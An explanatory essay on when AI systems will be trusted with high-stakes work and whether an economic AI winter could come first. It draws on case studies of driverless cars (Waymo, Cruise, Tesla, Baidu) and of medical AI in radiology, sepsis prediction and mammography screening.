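# When AI will do high-stakes work, and whether an economic AI winter will come first

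## High-stakes work, AI winters and how the two are connected

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for artificial intelligence (AI). By the traditional count there have been two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, and both came after researchers promised far more than their systems could do. The present boom began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centres and electricity for AI, and payments from customers will eventually have to cover the cost.

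Whether an AI winter comes first depends partly on what people can trust AI systems to do. Sceptics often claim both that AI is still years from doing work in which mistakes are serious or irreversible, and that funding may run out before such work brings in revenue. William Eden made an early version of this case on Twitter in 2023, arguing that AI systems were too unreliable and inscrutable, that a shortage of computing power would keep them from getting much better, and that they would not earn enough to meet expectations. Grunewald (2023) answered him point by point in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*. Much of their disagreement is about how much of the economy can use a system that is right 99 times in 100.

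### What makes work high-stakes

High-stakes work is work in which an error can cause death, serious loss or irreversible harm, and for which someone is answerable. Eden pointed out that reaching three or four "nines" (99.9% or 99.99% correct) is far harder than reaching one or two. A service that handles 250,000 cases a month makes 2,500 errors at 99% and 25 at 99.99%. A missed cancer and a misspelt name lower the average success rate by the same amount, but reliability also includes how bad a system's failures are and how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs.

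It also matters whether anyone can undo the error. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital work that resists automation, describes a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. The rules are clear and no other person is involved, but nobody can reverse the trade. The paper builds on the work of the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who in 1994 compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, because whoever acts now gives up the value of waiting for more information. The expected gain has to make up for that loss as well. *Metis AI* concludes that systems designed to maximise expected utility are the wrong tool for such decisions. That goes further than the economics, because Dixit and Pindyck's rule is itself a calculation of expected value that includes waiting among the choices, and a designer could build it into a machine. In practice, though, the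 machine's estimate of the loss would have to be right the first time.

A person who answers for a decision knows beforehand that they may lose a job, a licence or a lawsuit over it. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an engineer who expects to justify a software release behaves differently from a system that optimises a score. When an AI system errs, people investigate and alter the deployment around it, according to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026). Nobody can sue or imprison the system itself, as *No One to Blame* (2026) notes, and responsibility can spread across so many developers and users that no one answers for the error. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and halt them.

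*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design proposal for companies that give AI systems authority to act, combines all three features in the example of a bank. The bank would let a system carry out small, reversible acts alone and would review medium-sized ones afterwards. A person would have to approve acts above a certain amount in advance, and the bank would bar the system from some acts entirely. The proposal leaves the thresholds to future work. Setting them is the hard part, because each bank would do so according to how much risk it is willing to take.

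### Advice and autonomous use

An AI system gives advice when a person decides what to do with its output. Its use is autonomous when the output takes effect without a person checking each case. Radiology uses AI in both ways. The medical AI company Aidoc (2026) sells a program that triages abdominal CT scans so that a doctor can look at the urgent ones first. Its newer program, First Read, drafts chest X-ray reports, and a clinician gives final approval. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for a system that reports clearly normal mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them.

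Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reported the first autonomous AI for breast screening to receive a CE mark, which shows that a product meets the EU's rules for sale. An autonomous program for chest X-rays, ChestLink, had already received one, as FDAnews reported in *Oxipit Obtains CE Mark for Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application* (2022). ChestLink issues reports on X-rays without abnormalities, and its maker says it could automate up to 40% of daily reporting work.

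Vara's autonomy has narrow limits. At least one radiologist still reads every examination that the system does not class as clearly normal, and monitoring software returns a site to full human reading when performance signals leave a set range. Any rollout also has to follow national guidelines. So autonomous use can begin with the easiest cases in a high-stakes field, years before anyone would hand over the whole job, and a forecast of when AI "will be trusted" means little unless it specifies the cases. Autonomy also matters for revenue, because when AI only advises, the customer still pays for the radiologist's time, and the seller can charge only for the part of that time the AI saves.

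### Falling shares, falling spending and falling research

People use "winter" and "burst bubble" for at least three different events: a fall in share prices, a fall in spending on AI, and a fall in research activity. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a bubble as a period in which asset prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. When a bubble bursts, share prices fall. The largest part of AI spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money that companies spend on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply. A fall in research activity means fewer people and experiments devoted to new methods.

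Share prices have fallen sharply before without an AI winter. In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, Todd (2024) notes that the share price of the chip designer Nvidia fell by more than half in both 2018 and 2020, and by 60% in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Todd argues that investment can hold up through a crash because the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, earn steady revenue from other business. He has since said that this now seems less plausible, because debt pays for much more of the computing capacity than when he first wrote.

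Spending can fall while research carries on. Grunewald notes that corporate investment in AI seems to have dropped 49% from 2014 to 2015. Hardly anyone remembers that as a winter, and in March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A cut in spending also doesn't have to lower every company's share price. In IBTimes UK's *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30%*, the investor Steve Eisman expects slower AI investment to improve the big cloud companies' cash flow by the end of 2027, although he thinks a complete halt would put the United States into recession immediately.

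Research could also shrink during a boom if companies moved their money from open-ended work to products. Participants in a 2025 forum discussion, *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, disagreed about whether this had already happened. One cited the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who reportedly left OpenAI because the company wanted him to work on products. The same participant guessed that about 99% of recent capital had gone into turning language models into products, but admitted that this was an impression. Others pointed to the thousands of papers from Google DeepMind and to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. These anecdotes show only that research budgets don't have to rise and fall with total investment.

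An AI winter is defined by a fall in spending. Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, describes a winter as the stage at which enthusiasm wanes and investment dries up. Grunewald also requires investment to fall and, for a forecast, set the threshold at a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. A commenter objected that the dot-com crash would probably meet that threshold, although internet use kept growing from 2002 to 2010. Grunewald agreed that his threshold was permissive. The objection is weaker if the definition requires a lasting fall, but such a fall could still happen while the technology keeps improving. It would then be an economic AI winter, which comes because returns fail to cover costs. An interviewee in ITPro's *What might cause the 'AI bubble' to burst* called this a "reality check" on return on investment, rather than a failure of technology.

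### From late trust to a winter, step by step

The combined argument runs through six steps, and each rests on a premise that could be false.

1. **Trusted use comes late.** The premise is that reliability improves much more slowly than average performance, so that systems with impressive scores stay unfit for high-stakes work for years.
2. **Revenue therefore comes late.** This assumes that most of the money lies in high-stakes work. Eden held that the parts of the economy that can cope with 99% correct answers do not create or capture most of the value. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds a mechanism: AI companies earn money only when customers use the systems in real decisions, such as a loan or a diagnosis, and a customer can do so only as fast as it can defend those decisions to a regulator or a patient.
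3. **Lenders and shareholders lose patience.** Here the premise is that they want their return sooner than trusted use can supply it. Todd thought that AI revenue merely failing to double in a year could set off a sell-off.
4. **Spending falls.** That follows only if the spending depends on outside money and the companies cannot or will not replace it from their own profits.
5. **Progress slows.** The premise is that better systems require ever more computing power.
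6. **Trusted use comes later still.** For this, the slowdown has to hold back reliability at least as much as it holds back everything else. The argument then returns to its first step with a longer delay.

The size of the bill gives the third step some support. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that funding $500 billion of new data centres a year would take $2 trillion in combined annual revenue, and that the industry would probably fall $800 billion short. Mills (2026) reports in *Wall Street hits its limit on debt-fueled AI spending* that by 16 October 2026 financiers were openly doubting that the spending could pay off. They often have to judge by a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $1 billion in one month has a run rate of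 $12 billion, regardless of its revenue in the previous eleven months.

On the fourth step, Eisman estimates that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have promised about $2 trillion for computing capacity. He reasons that if they cannot pay, the cloud companies will delay chip orders and data centres. The weakest borrowers were already under strain in late 2026, when a bond of CoreWeave, which borrows to build computing facilities and rents them out, yielded close to 18%. The effect on companies with large profits is much less certain. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects investors to withdraw shallow investments after a bubble bursts but keep the core investment in AI progress.

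The fifth and sixth steps have a mathematical model behind them. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. On software tasks the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two assumptions. The horizon depends on training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute as well. Since horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, they derive

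growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute,

where c is a constant. Halve the growth of compute and the growth of the horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one consequence of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, with some levelling off at the top, and they do not call the result decisive. They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI reaches 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% success seven years later than the simple trend implies. The 80% standard is delayed more because AI is further from meeting it when the slowdown begins. High-stakes work usually demands far more than 80%, so slower spending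 growth would delay it longer for the same reason, even without an AI winter.

The model treats compute as the bottleneck on research, so it leaves out an important possibility, that AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, the testing organisation METR expects substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. It also expects limits on compute to slow the trend only "somewhat", as companies put more effort into algorithms.

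Timing weakens the loop further. Companies that halved their yearly capex would still be adding to their stock of chips. Todd argues that past investment has already determined much of the growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to slow it, and new advances could bring investors back in the meantime. This argument changed the mind of a reader who had pressed him on the danger of a self-reinforcing decline.

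### The opposing chain

Optimists, by contrast, think progress is fast and lower-stakes work already earns money, so revenue will arrive in time to fund the systems that high-stakes work needs.

In support of the first link, Grunewald argues that critics misjudge reliability because they focus on a system's newest abilities, at which it often fails, and hardly notice the tasks it has done well for years. For example, the language model GPT-3 sorted none of 50 lists of ten numbers correctly in one earlier test, while ChatGPT sorted five out of five. Sorting is a single, simple task, though, and Grunewald concedes that driving combines many tasks, that failure at any one can cause a crash, and that the last tenth takes longest.

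The second link contradicts Eden's premise about where the money is. Grunewald argues that plenty of complex work is not safety-critical, and that people are eager to use language models for it even without safeguards. Even in high-stakes fields, AI that gives advice earns money before autonomous AI does. Aidoc, for example, says that nearly 2,000 hospitals use its systems. A Financial Times article quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What are the implications if the AI boom turns to bust?* calls the story of trillions spent for little revenue "increasingly wrong". But a product can sell well and still earn far less than the $2 trillion a year in Bain's estimate, and the argument depends on revenue on roughly that scale.

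The last link is speed. AI could be deployed more slowly than the market expects even if the optimists are right about everything else. Todd thought it quite plausible that AI software would earn more than a trillion dollars a year by 2030, and held about half his equity exposure in AI companies, but he still saw a good chance that deployment would disappoint the market before then. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study in which 37 of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries led to bubbles, and notes that it often takes years or decades to find profitable uses for major technologies.

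Both sides can accept that autonomous use in high-stakes work will come later than other uses. They disagree about how much revenue those other uses can bring in, and how soon. If that revenue covers the cost of the data centres, the delay in trusting AI with high-stakes work will hold back some products but won't cause a winter. If it doesn't, the money could run out even while the systems are becoming reliable enough to trust. A recession or a rise in interest rates could also cut funding, whatever the state of the technology.

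## Driverless cars, from the first forecasts to paid service

Engineers have tried to automate driving for longer, and more publicly, than any other high-stakes job. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007 DARPA held a third race on the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars, and six finished.

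Two years later, Google started the self-driving project that became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Thirteen years passed between a convincing demonstration and the first public service. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. At Level 2, the kind of automation carmakers widely sell to the public, a driver has to stay alert and ready to take over.

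### The promises and what came of them

During those years executives kept announcing dates.

| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| September 2012: Google's co-founder Sergey Brin says ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 |
| August 2016: Ford promises a car without steering wheel or pedals for ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving company that Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
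| October 2016: Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| November 2017: General Motors (GM) plans to launch robotaxis at scale in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| April 2019: Musk predicts more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened a robotaxi service in 2025, with employees on board to supervise |

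Brin's forecast was about three years too early, and forecasts of large fleets were much less accurate. Waymo had roughly 4,000 vehicles in August 2026, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the number Musk predicted for 2020.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after a single crash in San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, misread the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The state's regulator accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on the robotaxis in December 2024.

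Ford and GM withdrew before robotaxis had earned them a profit, so part of the industry went through something like a small economic AI winter. Alphabet had plenty of other income and kept paying for Waymo.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. In September the company opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It also completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, a state record after a slow summer. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, took the ride count from the state regulator's data and found that nearly half the miles had no passenger.

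The revenue is still small. City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* puts Waymo's average revenue at $15 to $17 a trip. At half a million trips a week, that would be about $400 million a year, compared with the $2 trillion Bain thought the data-centre boom would need. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, roughly 500 times as many as Waymo would complete in a year at its March pace.

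Waymo's cars can still request information from a remote human agent in difficult or uncommon situations. Waymo says an outside audit found that this arrangement follows good industry practice. This is still autonomous use, since nobody checks each manoeuvre before the car makes it. But Waymo has to pay the agents, so its costs depend on how many cars each agent can serve.

### How many miles would prove that the cars are safe

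In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Call this rate r, and suppose that every mile carries the same independent risk. The chance of covering n miles without a death is then

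(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn).

Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would sometimes have a clean record by luck. For a clean record to count as evidence at 95% confidence, the chance of such luck has to be no more than 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

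Cars with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, because the chance of one death or none at the human rate must fall to 5%. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A higher human death rate makes the test shorter. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 224 million.

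By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. This is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it doesn't mean Waymo has passed their test. Waymo reports deaths only in a combined count with serious injuries, and says this is because it has not driven enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. Its total also includes miles driven by many versions of its software, and a change to the software could make the car safer or more dangerous.

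Comparing driverless cars with human drivers takes far fewer miles if serious injuries are counted as well as deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone per million miles. That is about twenty times the national death rate, so 14 million miles without such a crash would meet the same standard.

Since testing alone could hardly supply hundreds of millions of miles, Waymo had to rely on other evidence when it started its service. For example, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, near Phoenix, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set the crash off, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also cites another RAND study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting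 years for much safer ones.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

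Waymo has since applied the method to its 271.3 million miles. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same counties and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most and counts crashes regardless of fault. The newer results, given in crashes per million miles, come from Waymo itself.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
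| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one, so the true number may be higher. Even if it were six, the rate would be about 90% below the benchmark.

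Critics mostly object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the standard far too low. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than recent models with modern driver assistance. This addresses the objection that Waymo is being compared with older cars, but it doesn't resolve the one about drunk drivers.

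The adjustment for unreported crashes matters less. Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Location matters more. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. If human drivers in San Francisco had the same injury rate as those in Phoenix, Waymo's rate there would be about 66% lower than the human rate instead of 90% lower.

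Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because there is nobody inside to hurt. But a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the rate of those deployments is 95% below the rate for human drivers.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a smaller but still large difference. It used the descriptions in federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. By city, the overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

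The study depends on the researchers' judgement of each report and on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies don't disclose theirs, so nobody could calculate a rate for Cruise, which had 50 of the reportable crashes. Lower speeds make crashes less severe, and Jacobs adds in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

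Together, the studies give good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on city streets in mostly warm places. They give much less evidence about freeways and almost none about snow, which is rare in the cities the data came from.

### Tesla and the Chinese services

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and Musk said the human supervisors would be gone by the end of that year. According to Engadget, Tesla seems to have removed them in Austin only in August 2026, when a crowdsourced tracker showed nobody supervising any of 170 rides over two weeks. Some earlier rides that looked unsupervised had remote human drivers.

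By the end of September, Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without a supervisor inside, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026). That is less than 1% of Waymo's total. In July, after 380,000 miles, Tesla described its record as free of notable incidents, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The clean record is weak evidence of safety, because an average driver on Waymo's benchmark would expect 1.4 injury crashes over 380,000 miles and have about a one-in-four chance of having none.

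Tesla is adding cars quickly. On 17 November 2026 the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla owners may be able to let their cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones of Tesla's robotaxi network.

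China has services on a scale closer to Waymo's. Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu, completed 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, Baidu (2026) announced in July. By August it had operated in 28 cities worldwide and driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a driver. Baidu (2026) reports one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres but does not make clear whether that includes airbags in other vehicles, so the figure is hard to compare with Waymo's.

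On 1 April 2026 at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan with passengers trapped inside, according to CMC Markets' *BIDU, PONY and WRD*. A fleet that shares software and communications can fail all at once, unlike human drivers, who make mistakes separately, and a low average crash rate doesn't protect against that. Two weeks later the Chinese industry ministry announced that it had told local authorities to tighten supervision, and Apollo Go continued to expand.

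### What caused the delay

Rare situations account for much of the difficulty, because a car that handles ordinary traffic can still fail badly when something unusual happens. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to the trade magazine EV Design & Manufacturing, the car's system struggled to identify her at the roadside, failed to predict that she would cross and did not make the right evasive move. The Cruise car in 2023 failed differently, by pulling over when it should have stayed where it was. Waymo still has such problems. Federal agencies have investigated how its cars behave around school buses, and police or firefighters in San Francisco sometimes have to deal with stuck vehicles.

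IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimates that only about a third of crashes came from mistakes that automated cars would avoid by perceiving better than people and not becoming incapacitated. To prevent the rest, designers would also have to make the cars put safety ahead of riders' preferences. Waymo's 68% reduction is about twice that share, which suggests that cautious driving also matters, although slow streets may explain part of the reduction.

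Regulation is harder to blame in general, because companies under the same rules have had different results. California still requires a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi, while Waymo gives 1.5 million driverless rides a month there. Texas let Tesla run cars with nobody inside, but Tesla took more than a year to do so across its Austin fleet. So permits delayed Tesla in California, but the technology or the company's own caution must have delayed it in Texas. Regulators had their largest effect on Cruise, after its cars were already on the road.

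Liability has so far affected the price of insurance more than the start of service. A robotaxi company usually runs the cars itself and can take responsibility for them. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that an American insurers' association wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently. Responsibility will be less clear when private owners add their cars to a company's network.

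The cost of each vehicle was a serious obstacle but has fallen. Baidu's sixth-generation car costs about $30,000 in parts, according to City News Service, and the price of its laser sensors has dropped by more than 70%. The Chinese company Pony.ai says its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen make an operating profit per vehicle. Research is a much larger burden. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai spent $60.1 million on research and development, more than its entire revenue of $44.6 million, according to *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%* in the Hong Kong newspaper am730. It had 2,768 robotaxis by then, and a much larger fleet would spread the cost of research over more cars.

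Expanding to a new city also takes time, because the cars need detailed maps and companies have to build up local operations. Waymo added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It then went from 10 cities in March 2026 to 14 in September. New cities seem to have become easier to add, or at least Waymo can now add several at once.

### Decades of waiting, or a late start and a fast spread

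Both descriptions fit part of the record. The first public driverless service opened 16 years after the first desert race, and six years later most Americans still can't order a driverless ride. Anyone who claims that AI will do high-stakes work autonomously within a year or two of an impressive demonstration has to explain why driving took so much longer.

Once the service worked, though, it spread quickly. Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six or seven months. The company drove more than a third of all its driverless miles in the first half of 2026. Anyone judging the technology in 2023, when Cruise was off the road and Argo AI had closed, would have missed almost all of this growth.

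For investors, how long growth takes to arrive matters as much as the growth itself. A company that needed robotaxi revenue by 2021 failed even if its engineers were right about where the technology was going. AI developers with other income can wait, as Alphabet did, but those that borrow in the expectation of early revenue are closer to the position of Cruise and Argo AI, which depended on continued funding from parent companies or backers.

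Driving may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI will take on other high-stakes work. AI could spread faster in other fields because software can reach new customers without anyone building a car or mapping a city. But many professions have no measure of human performance as clear as the one that police records and mileage provide for driving, which could slow adoption.

The fast spread may not last either. Goldman Sachs Research expects the global commercial robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to about 1 million in 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). The fleet would have to grow tenfold roughly every 28 months. Waymo's rides grew faster than that from 2024 to 2026, but from a small base and partly because each car gave more rides. To reach a million robotaxis, companies will have to build and pay for the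 cars.

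## Medical AI in radiology, diagnosis and prescribing

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates this prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if hospitals need them mainly to read images accurately.

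### Radiologists ten years later

Demand for radiologists has grown since Hinton spoke. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, increased its radiology staff by 55% in a decade. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) cites a US government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

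Hospitals also struggle to fill posts. In its 2024 census, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the country had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. The San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). Technologists operate the scanners, so a shortage limits how many images radiologists or AI can read.

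Radiology has also adopted more AI than any other branch of medicine. By February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, and 1,041 of them (77%) were for radiology. Radiologists use these radiology devices to put urgent scans at the front of the queue, improve image quality and help summarise reports.

### Why accurate reading did not replace the job

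Most of these devices do one narrow task, such as looking for one kind of abnormality on one kind of scan. Radiologists also examine patients, carry out procedures, advise other doctors and decide which findings matter. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) timed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that, it would free about 18% of their time, which growing demand for scans could quickly use up.

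AI can also add work. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each finding is real. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón gives the example of software marking a nipple on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour. He rates AI about equal to a general radiologist at reading emergency chest and bone X-rays, but below a specialist in those images. Emergency doctors without a radiologist at hand therefore gain more from it than specialists do.

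Medical AI is often less accurate when it is used at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from some American hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on the outside X-rays. They could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than in another, so a network could score well partly by recognising the source of the X-ray, which would not help it detect pneumonia at other hospitals.

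Payment and liability keep radiologists involved even when the software is accurate. American insurers pay for a physician's interpretation and seldom pay extra for an AI's, so a hospital recovers the cost of the software only if it saves staff time. But radiologists are liable for errors in the reports they sign, so they have good reason to read each scan as carefully as before.

iKang, a Chinese company with more than 150 preventive-medicine branches, interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. After it gave the first round of reading to AI, it employed fewer radiologists, according to Gong, Li and Liu (2026) in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*. Routine check-ups involve a lot of standard image reading and little of a hospital radiologist's other work, so Hinton's advice fits iKang much better than it fits the Mayo Clinic.

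### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outside researchers had properly tested it.

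*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, and guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model achieved 0.63 in Michigan.

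At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors had already given many of the 843 patients antibiotics in time. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, and the study covered only one hospital system. In 2022, though, Epic overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data, which addresses the weakness Zech and colleagues found in the pneumonia networks.

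### Mammography with fewer human readings

In much of Europe, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could safely replace many of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see which areas the software had marked as suspicious.

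Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262 in the standard group, or 5.0 per 1,000. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which are often more dangerous.

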